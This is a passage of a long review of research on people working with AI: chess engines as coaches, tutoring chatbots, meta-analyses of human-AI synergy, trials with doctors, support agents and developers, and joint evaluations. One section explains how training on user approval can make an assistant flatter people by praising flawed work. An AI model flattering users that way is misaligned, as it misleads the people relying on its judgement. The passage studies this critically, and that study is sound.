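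*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduced the bots trained on human games because tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat. The bots make it easier to compare methods, but they can't show whether a person would find a teammate frustrating. In Jha and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings of frustration did not match the scores.

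## Helping people understand and learn from stronger machines

The AI partners described so far help people only while they are present. A strong machine could also act as a coach, teaching people something they can later use without it. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, point out that synergy is the wrong measure for this, because a machine has no score of its own for how much a person learns. Researchers can instead measure

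learning gain = P(H) after training − P(H) before training

where the person works alone both times. To find out how much of the gain is due to the machine, they also need to know how much people would have improved through ordinary practice.

### Finding concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that many human chess concepts had emerged inside AlphaZero's network, although it had learned chess only by self-play. People have more to learn from a machine if it also uses concepts that they don't. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for such concepts and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

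They represent a concept as a vector v, a list of weights for the network's internal numbers z. One of the layers they studied has 16,384 such numbers for each position. The weighted sum v · z measures how strongly the concept is present.

To find a vector, the researchers compare two lines of play from AlphaZero's search, one that the program chose and one that it rated as clearly worse. They look for the vector with the smallest total weight (ignoring signs) for which

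v · z(chosen line, step t) ≥ v · z(rejected line, step t)

at every step t. In practice this needs a margin, because otherwise a list of zeros would satisfy it. Suppose the network had only three internal numbers:

| | Chosen line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After one move | 5, 2, 7 | 5, 1, 6 |
| After two moves | 4, 3, 6 | 6, 1, 8 |

Only the second number is higher on the chosen line at both steps, so v = (0, 1, 0) works. Keeping the weights small tends to produce a vector that uses few of the internal numbers. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also compare the chosen line with several worse ones that branch off at different points, which makes a meaningless match less likely.

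The researchers looked for concepts in positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. This favours ideas the program learned late in training, which are likely to be complex. Most of the resulting vectors were still useless for teaching, because they described something familiar or applied to only one position. The researchers therefore filtered the vectors in two ways.

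The researchers first filtered the concepts by teachability. For each concept, they collected positions in which it motivated AlphaZero's plan. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They kept a concept only if this training taught the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

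The other filter was novelty. The researchers recorded the network's internal numbers for positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games, and extracted the main patterns in each set. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the patterns:

novelty = error using human patterns − error using AlphaZero's patterns

They kept a concept only if this was positive no matter how many patterns they used. This filter removed another 27.1 per cent, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

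The novelty score shows that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. A person may still have thought of it before, and Schut and colleagues accept that novelty in chess is partly subjective.

In one of their examples, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. Provoking a weakness like this is a familiar idea, but the pawn move also left Black's king exposed, which allowed White to give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later. AlphaZero gave up 9 points of material for 6, by the usual count, for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost.

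### Teaching four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each grandmaster first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each phase had four puzzles per concept. Nobody named or described the concepts to the grandmasters. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

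| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | 21 |

(The journal article prints the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15, but the gain it gives fits 7 out of 16. So does the 44 per cent reported in an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023).)

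All four improved, but that would happen by chance one time in 16 if each had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but by their own counts it must be at least 0.32 if each concept is one observation. At 0.32 the gain is still statistically significant, but much less clearly.

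Even a gain too large to be due to chance might not come from learning the concepts. The new puzzles may have been easier, since the researchers divided the puzzles at random and each player saw only a few. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may also have prompted the players to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas.

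A control group would help separate these explanations. Some grandmasters could study AlphaZero's solutions to random positions and then take the same final test. The researchers made this comparison with the student networks but not with people. In the networks, training on a concept's positions also improved play in random positions, so part of the benefit was general, and the same could be true of the grandmasters.

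In the study, a few of the world's best players chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples. Its authors call this a proof of concept. They did not test whether the players remembered the ideas later or won more games with them. The scores also can't be used to judge which player learned best, because each studied different concepts.

Outside the laboratory, top chess players have studied neural-network engines for years. Magnus Carlsen said in 2019 that AlphaZero had made him "a very different player in terms of style". *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) looked for effects of these engines in 11.6 million decisions by elite players. It found that the quality of their moves had mostly improved steadily over four decades, and that the new engines had not yet made a significant difference to the best players. Players can change their style without making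 better moves, and those at this level have little room to improve.

Only the youngest top players improved substantially in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet became common. Because both spread at the same time, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from engines and how much from easier access to games and opponents.

### Practising against chess computers

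Most people who learned from chess machines did so by playing against them. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied the effect on tournament players by comparing Western Europe, where commercial chess computers went on sale in 1977, with the Soviet Union, where they were practically unavailable until 1989. The study tracked how players in both regions developed from 1970 to 2000, using data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 games.

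Access to chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 Elo points on average. That raises a player's expected score against an otherwise equal opponent from 50 to about 51.6 per cent. Gaessler and Piezunka knew only where players lived, not whether they owned a computer, so the effect on those who trained with one was probably larger.

Several details suggest that the computers caused the gain. The gap between the regions opened after 1977 and closed after 1989. The benefit went mainly to players weaker than the best computer on sale, and it was larger in countries with fewer chess events, where human opponents were harder to find. Players also seemed to improve more with the white pieces, though the difference between the colours was not statistically significant. People usually played White against early computers because the computers always opened the same way when they had White.

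Gaessler and Piezunka also argue that these players didn't learn to exploit human mistakes as well as other players did, because a computer doesn't blunder through tiredness or lack of concentration. They tested this in games between Western and Soviet players, counting the worst 10 per cent of moves as blunders. An opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to computers and 29.6 points for those with access.

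The difference is statistically significant but small. Players with access were still more likely to win after a blunder. Their advantage was 4.9 points in games with a blunder, compared with 7.7 points in games without one. So they could exploit mistakes, but slightly less well than their general improvement would suggest. Part of the difference may arise because a stronger player would have won some of the games with blunders anyway.

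If the explanation is right, a training partner should sometimes make the mistakes people make, as Gaessler and Piezunka suggest. Maia already does this and can be set to the level of a player's next opponent. The evidence on how well Maia predicts moves doesn't show whether people learn more from playing it than from playing an ordinary engine.

A chess player who trains against a computer practises the whole game and has to work out the lessons alone. AlphaZero's puzzles direct the player's attention to a particular idea, but the player still has to work out what it is. Neither method uses words, which avoids the risk of a misleading explanation but may make learning slower, at least for people who are not grandmasters.

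### Fluent, correct and faithful explanations

An explanation in words can be good in three ways. It is fluent if it reads well, correct if what it says is true, and faithful if it gives the reasons that actually led to the decision.

Suppose an engine recommends a rook move, and a language model explains that the rook now attacks a knight that can't escape. The explanation is fluent, but it is wrong if the knight can escape. If the knight is trapped, the explanation is correct, but it still isn't faithful if the engine chose the move to prepare an exchange of queens.

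A student who wants to play better mainly needs correct explanations. Someone deciding whether to trust the machine's next decision also needs explanations that are faithful to how the machine chooses, because a true statement about one move may reveal nothing about that process.

Researchers rarely test whether reasoning is faithful. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 recent studies of chess and strategic reasoning. Nine dealt with explanation, six evaluated whether explanations were correct or useful, and five evaluated whether reasoning was faithful.

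As chess teachers, engines evaluate positions very well but can't explain their evaluations in words, while language models write easily about chess but often misjudge positions. *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini S I, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines the two in a system called LLAMIA. Its language model can query a version of the engine Leela about the current position, or try out a move and query the resulting position.

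An engine would normally answer such a request with text listing its preferred moves, their probabilities and its estimate of the result. LLAMIA receives this text, and a small additional network also translates the engine's internal numbers into 32 inputs that the language model can process like words. For comparison, the researchers trained a second version that received only the text.

Twelve players rated at least 1700 read commentary from both versions on 15 positions. They preferred LLAMIA's 72 per cent of the time and had no preference 10 per cent of the time. On a five-point scale, they rated LLAMIA 4.3 for accuracy and 4.2 for insight, compared with 3.2 and 2.5 for the text-only version. The 1.1-point gap in accuracy is large on such a scale, although Harini S I and colleagues describe the two as comparable in accuracy. Both versions wrote grammatical prose, so fluency alone would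 not explain the players' preference.

Players can rate commentary highly merely because it sounds insightful. So the researchers also asked the players, after reading the commentary, to judge who was winning, and measured how closely their answers correlated with Stockfish's evaluations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together perfectly.

| What the players read | Simple positions | Complex positions |
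|---|---|---|
| No commentary | – | 0.15 |
| Text-only version | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| LLAMIA | 0.82 | 0.69 |

In complex positions, LLAMIA's commentary helped a great deal, while the text-only version's hardly helped at all. This is better evidence than the players' opinions, but the test used only five positions at each level of difficulty. The same people also judged each position after reading several commentaries, so an earlier commentary could have influenced a later answer.

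The experiment tests whether commentary is correct and useful, not whether it faithfully gives the engine's reasons for a move. LLAMIA's commentary does depend on the engine's internal numbers. When the researchers replaced some of the 32 inputs with unrelated ones during training, an automated score for its commentary fell. But this doesn't show that any particular sentence gives the engine's real reason. The training rewarded commentary that another language model scored highly, which could encourage a plausible reason as easily as the real one.

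Researchers could test the commentary's faithfulness by finding the part of the engine that represents the stated reason, changing it, and checking whether the engine still prefers the same move. If the stated reason for a rook move is that the knight is trapped, removing that information should lower the engine's evaluation of the move.

### Learning with language assistants

LLAMIA's readers could see the commentary while they judged each position. This doesn't show whether reading it would help them judge the next position without it, which is what matters most in schools.

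*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied how generative AI affects learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, or a tutoring version of that chatbot. Teachers had supplied the tutoring version with solutions and common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

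| Help during practice | Practice score compared with books alone | Exam score compared with books alone |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | about the same |

Augmentation was therefore large in both groups, but one group learned less than students who practised in the ordinary way, and the other learned no more. Many students used the standard chatbot to get answers, so they practised less of the mathematics themselves. On average, they did not realise they had done worse in the exam.

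The standard chatbot often got these problems wrong. Current models would make far fewer mistakes, but students might still learn less, because more reliable answers are more tempting to copy. The tutoring version prevented the loss, but disappointingly, students who did much better in practice did no better on the exams. The exams came soon after practice and covered only part of the year's material, so the trial didn't measure the effect of using such tools for years.

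A player who trained against a chess computer from the 1980s had to find every move alone, since the computer played only the other side. The standard chatbot, by contrast, could also do the student's part of the work.

Other studies have found similar but less clear results. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 could test cause and effect. In general, students learned more when they used AI for explanations or practice than when it did their work for them. But neither use helped consistently, so a school can't assume that a tool will improve learning just because it explains things.

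### How far researchers can see inside the machine

A mathematics tutor can rely on explanations that teachers have already checked. But if a machine's network contains knowledge that no person has, someone has to extract it before people can learn it.

Familiar concepts are harder to find in the parts of a network that matter most for strong play. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent ideas people lack, or familiar ones in a form the test can't detect.

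Schut and colleagues' method doesn't need a list of human concepts, but it finds only concepts that a simple weighted sum can capture, and it treats each plan as the result of a single concept. It also doesn't describe the concepts it finds. The researchers wrote their own descriptions of the examples and warn that these may not capture the full idea.

Language models are larger than a chess network and do many more things. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities, partly because a complete account of how a model works had proved so difficult. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* explains that the team will concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text looks more feasible than a complete account, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that do this.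 However, the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence against a model that behaves badly.

Such a translation can be fluent and still wrong about what the model is computing, so it needs the same tests of faithfulness as any other explanation. Occasional errors matter much more when people rely on the translation to decide whether a model is safe than when it only suggests where a researcher should look.

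### When results outrun their authors' understanding

In mathematics and theoretical computer science, a result can be correct without anyone understanding it. A proof-checking program can confirm that every step of a proof follows, but a person who wants to use the idea elsewhere has to know why it works.

In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, the program committee of a leading conference in theoretical computer science observes that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's experimental rules for 2027 still let authors use AI, but every submission needs a video in which one of them explains the work.

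The rule gives authors a reason to learn what their paper says and gives reviewers something besides the text to judge. But a fluent video may not show much understanding either, since an author could rehearse a script that AI wrote. Live questions would be a harder test because authors couldn't rehearse their answers as easily. The grandmasters' final puzzles had to be new for the same reason.

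## How well people work with language assistants

Most people who ask a language assistant for help at work want to get a job done, whether or not they learn anything from it. Hundreds of experiments have measured how much the assistant helps. On average, people do better with AI than without it, but not as well as the person or the AI would have done alone, whichever is better.

### The average result

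The largest summary is the October 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers 420 papers on generative AI. Their 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Results from both are in standard deviations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
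| Comparisons used for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Synergy | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Comparisons used for synergy | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, augmentation of 0.53 moves an average person past about 70 per cent of the people working without AI.

Synergy looks worse in the newer analysis, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The newer figure comes from only 54 experiments, and leaving out eight outliers changes it from −0.35 to −0.20. Generative AI evidently hasn't made synergy easy to achieve, but there is no good evidence that it has made synergy harder.

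The results behind these averages varied a lot, depending on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In the 2024 data, pairs outperformed the person alone by 0.46 when the person was better, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the newer studies, people improved a lot when the AI was better than they were, but not when it was worse. People who are better than the AI may therefore not gain from generative AI as they did from older AI.

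The 2024 analysis also found that synergy was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, though the second figure could be due to chance. The difference may be because creative work includes routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer.

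The newer analysis supports this idea. Augmentation and synergy were both higher when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In 2024, only three experiments had divided the work in advance, which was too few to tell whether this helped.

How people and language assistants divide the work probably matters too. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Chen and Chan on creative writing. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model gave feedback on their drafts. When the model did most of the writing, experts did worse, because they stayed too close to its text.

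The two meta-analyses differ on AI explanations. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers focus less on them. In the 2026 one, people improved more when the AI gave explanations. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, improved less than other people, so experiments that recruit them may understate how much AI helps other workers.

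These comparisons don't show causation, because experiments with explanations may also have had better models or more motivated participants. The researchers also tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. Smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, so 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A second AI model agreed with 90 per cent of the decisions based on abstracts and 83 per cent of those based on full papers. It also checked the means, standard deviations and sample sizes for 30 papers and found no errors. These results are reassuring, though two models can make the same mistake.

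### Doctors and support agents

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. All of them could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

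So the doctors hardly benefited from access to GPT-4, even though it diagnosed better than they did. One possible reason is that the researchers wrote careful prompts when they tested GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own. Also, doctors in earlier studies often kept a wrong answer after seeing a correct suggestion from an AI.

A follow-up by Goh and colleagues in 2025 tested 92 doctors on decisions about a patient's care, such as which treatment to choose, rather than on diagnosis. Doctors scored 6.5 points higher with GPT-4 than with conventional resources, but spent about two minutes longer on each case. Their scores with GPT-4 were about the same as GPT-4's alone. The kind of question therefore seems to matter even when the profession and the assistant are the same. Both trials used written cases and a now old model.

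Results from customer service are more favourable. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, which agents could use or ignore. Agents with access resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents worked faster and better, while the best agents worked slightly faster but with a small drop in quality.

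The assistant had learned from past conversations, including what successful agents did, so it could pass their habits on to newcomers. The best agents already had those habits. Some of the improvement persisted during assistant outages, which suggests that agents had learned from it. The assistant was introduced in stages rather than in a randomised trial, but the study measured real work over months.

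### Software developers

In software, the best-known trial found that AI slowed people down. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were large and open-source, meaning anyone can read the code and propose changes. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

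The researchers measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and found an increase of 19 per cent. At that rate, a two-hour task takes about 2 hours 23 minutes. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 per cent.

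Screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects.

Earlier studies had mostly found that AI made developers faster. In one, it cut the time needed to build a basic web server by 56 per cent, but that is a small, self-contained task of a kind common in AI models' training data. Other studies counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, but these counts can rise without developers getting more done. In the trial by Becker and colleagues, developers with AI wrote 47 per cent more lines for each hour they had expected a task to take, yet they took longer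 to finish. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) recommends measuring delivery time, defects, security and how easy the code is to maintain.

Becker and colleagues work at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and included ten of the original developers.

| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
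|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later results suggest a gain, but both intervals include zero. The sample had also become less representative. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long a single task had taken.

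METR therefore thinks the true gain is probably larger than these figures, but calls its own data very weak evidence of how much larger. The first trial shows that skilled people can misjudge whether AI is helping them, but it provides little evidence of how much today's tools help.

The problem with the second trial will probably spread to other kinds of work. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it for a comparison, and those who refuse may be the ones it helps most.

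### Why the workplaces differ

A simple model explains part of the difference. Suppose a task takes someone T minutes alone. Asking the assistant and checking its answer takes t minutes, and the answer is usable with probability a. If it isn't usable, the person does the whole task. The average time with the assistant is then

t + (1 − a) × T

so the assistant saves time only if a is greater than t/T.

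Suppose asking the assistant and checking its answer takes 15 minutes, and the answer is usable 40 per cent of the time. A newcomer who needs 60 minutes to do the task alone needs, on average, 15 + 0.6 × 60 = 51 minutes with the assistant, and saves 9. An expert who needs 30 minutes alone needs 15 + 0.6 × 30 = 33, and loses 3.

The open-source developers were like the expert in that they knew their code well, and the slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. A new support agent is more like the newcomer, and can check a suggested reply in seconds. Better models raise *a*, which may be why the later software results look more favourable.

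The model doesn't fit the first diagnosis trial, where the assistant's answers were usually good but the doctors had trouble benefiting from them.

The trials also measured different things: scores on written cases, issues resolved per hour and time to finish a task. The software and customer-service studies didn't test the AI alone, so they don't measure synergy.

### Rewarding the whole conversation

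An assistant's training also affects how good a partner it is. Reinforcement learning from human feedback mostly rewards each reply on its own, which can lead the assistant to guess what a user wants instead of asking a useful question.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for what happens in the rest of the conversation. A second language model plays the user. It has a goal that the assistant can't see, such as an article it wants to end up with. After each possible reply, the program simulates several ways the conversation could continue and calculates

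reward for a reply = average score of the conversations that follow it

The score of a conversation is

task success − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

Task success is how well the final result matches a known good one, such as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. The penalty covers the text the user has to read and write. A third language model rates interactivity. Simulating whole conversations takes a lot of computation, so the researchers stop after a few turns. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between quality and computation.

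In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply immediately gives code that also deletes common words such as "the", which the user never requested. Another reply is a question about which options the user wants. A language model that scored replies only on how helpful they looked rated the first higher, apparently because it seemed more complete. The reward based on future conversations was much higher for the second, which led to a correct program.

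Wu and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way. The table compares one trained version with the original model, both with and without instructions to ask questions. All three talked to simulated users.

| | Original | Told to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the target document (0–100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs that passed the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
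| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The reported 18.5 per cent improvement in task performance is relative. In absolute terms, the gains over the better alternative are 1.8 to 4 points, and the model still failed most of the programming and mathematics tasks.

It had also begun to ask for clarification too often. On a separate set of questions, it asked in 53 per cent of the ambiguous cases, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o. But it also asked in about 28 per cent of the cases that were already clear, where GPT-4o rarely did.

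In a test, 201 people each wrote a document with one of the three assistants. Those who used CollabLLM were 17.6 per cent more satisfied and took 10.4 per cent less time than those who used the original model. One person liked that it made them think of things they "never thought of", while others complained about having to repeat information. The participants rated their own documents, so we don't know whether other readers would have found them better. The time saved doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and it is encouraging that people finished sooner even though the assistant asked more questions.

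### How approval turns into flattery

One user of the original model complained that it "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". AI researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear at the expense of what is true or useful. We can't tell from one comment why the model was so agreeable, but training on approval could plausibly produce this behavior.

Suppose people show an assistant their business plans, some of which have a serious flaw. The assistant can praise a flawed plan or point out the flaw.

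| Reply to a flawed plan | User's rating of the reply | Chance that the business succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | 9 out of 10 | 20% |
| Criticism | 6 out of 10 | 50% |

Training an assistant on immediate ratings makes it more likely to praise a user's work, even when criticism would help more. This can happen without anyone intending it, if the people giving the ratings enjoy praise and haven't yet discovered the flaw in the work.

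Praise then stops being informative. If half of all plans are good and the assistant praises every good plan and 95 per cent of the flawed ones, the chance that a praised plan is good is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 51 per cent

so the user has learned almost nothing. Flattery also undermines teamwork, because people tend to stick to a wrong answer when an AI agrees with it, as the quiz players did.

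Looking further ahead solves the problem only if the final score depends on results. Wu and colleagues could compare a program or a calculation with a correct one, so agreeing with a user's mistake would not have earned a good score for task success. Many requests, such as one for feedback on a business plan, have no correct answer. If training relied instead on the user's satisfaction at the end of the conversation, a flattered user might still give a high rating, because the plan's flaws can take years to show.

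### Testing people and assistants together

Developers tend to improve whatever benchmarks measure, and most benchmarks test AI without people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this pushes AI towards replacing people, since a model gets no credit for asking a good question or helping someone learn. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that making an AI as accurate as possible on its own can make a person and the AI perform worse together, because people find it harder to predict when a complex model will be wrong.

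*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) provides a shared workspace for testing teams of a person and an AI agent on three tasks: planning a trip, analysing a table of data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. Both can edit the result and send messages at any time. In a small comparison with 20 professionals, 70 per cent preferred this to a turn-based version.

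The researchers first tested agents with a simulated user who had extra information about the task. Agents that could talk to the user often produced better results than agents working alone, but they also failed more often to finish within 30 steps. Shao and colleagues scored only the finished results. Counting unfinished tasks as zero gives a less flattering comparison for trip planning:

| Agent | Finished | Score when finished | Score counting failures as zero |
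|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, alone | 99% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with user | 68% | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with user and extra planning | 94% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, alone | 87% | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, with user and extra planning | 74% | 0.67 | 0.49 |

With the extra planning step, the agent first decides whether to act, send a message or wait. This step made collaboration worthwhile for Claude but not quite for GPT-4o.

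Real people did better, and in 150 sessions with 99 people, every team finished because the people made sure it did. When they used GPT-4o with the planning step, they preferred the joint result to the agent's solo work in 86 per cent of cases for trips, 74 per cent for data analysis and 66 per cent for the research review. They may have favoured work they had helped to shape. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so the experiment can't measure augmentation or establish synergy.

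In 65 per cent of the sessions, the agent communicated badly, for example by working without telling the person what it was doing. In 40 per cent, it lost track of the situation, for example by asking about something the person had already explained. Simulated users exposed a similar pattern of failures, which makes them useful for finding problems early. However, the models are two years old, and newer ones may fail in other ways.

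Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want such tests to become standard. They call them "centaur evaluations". Each one specifies who the people are, what they and the AI can see and do, and how to score the result. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes the result as a production function, which economists use to relate output to capital and labour:

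Y = f(K, L)

The team's performance is Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of computing and L is the minutes of human time. The person alone scores f(0, L) and the AI alone scores f(K, 0), so one evaluation measures both augmentation and synergy.

Unlike a single synergy score, the function also shows how much each extra minute of human help improves the result. Suppose an AI scores 70 alone, 78 with ten minutes of help and 80 with twenty. The first ten minutes add 0.8 points per minute and the next ten add only 0.2, so a busy expert should probably stop after ten and move on to another task.

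The main objection is that human participants are slow and expensive. They also differ from one another, so a leaderboard would need many of them to separate two similar models. Kulveit and colleagues propose testing the AI alone first, then with simulated users, and with real people only when it is close to release. They warn that simulated users don't get tired or show the full range of human biases. A model trained and tested only with such users might work well with other language models but not with people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's evaluations are still in preparation, so it isn't yet clear how well the idea works in practice.

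### Whether synergy is the right yardstick

Even in a well-run joint test, researchers have to decide what counts as success. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that researchers rely too much on complementarity, another name for synergy. It is a relative measure, so a bad doctor and a bad program achieve it if they do slightly better together than either does alone, even if they still do badly. An average gain can also hide losses for some groups of patients. And since researchers can calculate complementarity only once they know the right answers, a doctor can't use it to decide whom to believe about a current patient.

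They start instead from the position of someone who has to accept the result, such as a patient or a judge. They argue that this person is justified in accepting it if the process that produced it is reliable. A record of synergy is evidence of reliability, but a process can be reliable without it. If an AI never made a mistake, no team could beat it, yet a team that always followed it would be perfectly reliable. Synergy isn't sufficient for reliability either, because reliability also depends on training, monitoring and whether the system suits the task.

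Their forensic example shows why a lab might not pursue synergy. An examiner and a speaker-recognition program both compare a recorded robbery call with a suspect's voice, and they usually agree. Working together further would improve accuracy slightly, but the examiner would have to document every step and defend it in court, while other cases waited. The lab does better to stick to the kinds of recordings on which it has validated the program and to have colleagues review the work.

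Ferrario and colleagues put this trade-off into a formula:

net gain = (error of the better party − error of the team) − λ × cost

where λ is the smallest improvement an institution demands for each unit of cost. Suppose a doctor is wrong in 15 per cent of cases, an AI in 10 per cent and the two together in 8 per cent, and working together takes five extra minutes per case. The gross gain is 2 percentage points. A hospital that demands 0.5 points per minute gets a net gain of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, and one that demands 0.3 gets +0.5. The same team passes in one hospital and fails in the other, so a hospital should choose λ before it sees the results. Otherwise it could pick whichever value supports the decision it already prefers.

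These are good reasons not to judge a partnership by synergy alone, though they are weaker reasons to stop measuring it. A hospital may want a doctor to make the final diagnosis because someone has to be accountable for it, and then augmentation is the relevant measure of the assistant. But if the doctor and the AI together miss more cancers than the AI alone, the arrangement harms patients, and the hospital can weigh that harm only if someone has tested the AI alone.

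Trust, like learning, needs to be measured separately. Kulveit and colleagues cite a review which found that trust in an AI teammate tends to fall over time because people overestimate the AI at first. The important measure is whether people rely on the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which a questionnaire about how much they trust it can't show.

Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to make synergy a legal requirement, because companies would then aim for a small measurable gain and neglect everything else that makes a process reliable. They would rather regulators require monitoring, incident reports and new tests after significant changes. An update can alter which mistakes the AI makes, and a doctor who has learned when to overrule the old version may overrule the new one in the wrong cases.

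## What chess can and cannot tell us about other work

Trials of language assistants take so long that the models are often out of date when the results appear. Chess experiments are quicker and more exact, but how well their results apply to offices and hospitals depends on how closely the work there resembles chess.

### Which features of chess hold elsewhere

Six features of chess matter for the comparison:

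- Everybody knows the goal, and it never changes.
- Both players can see the whole position.
- Every game has a definite result, and an engine can score a move in seconds.
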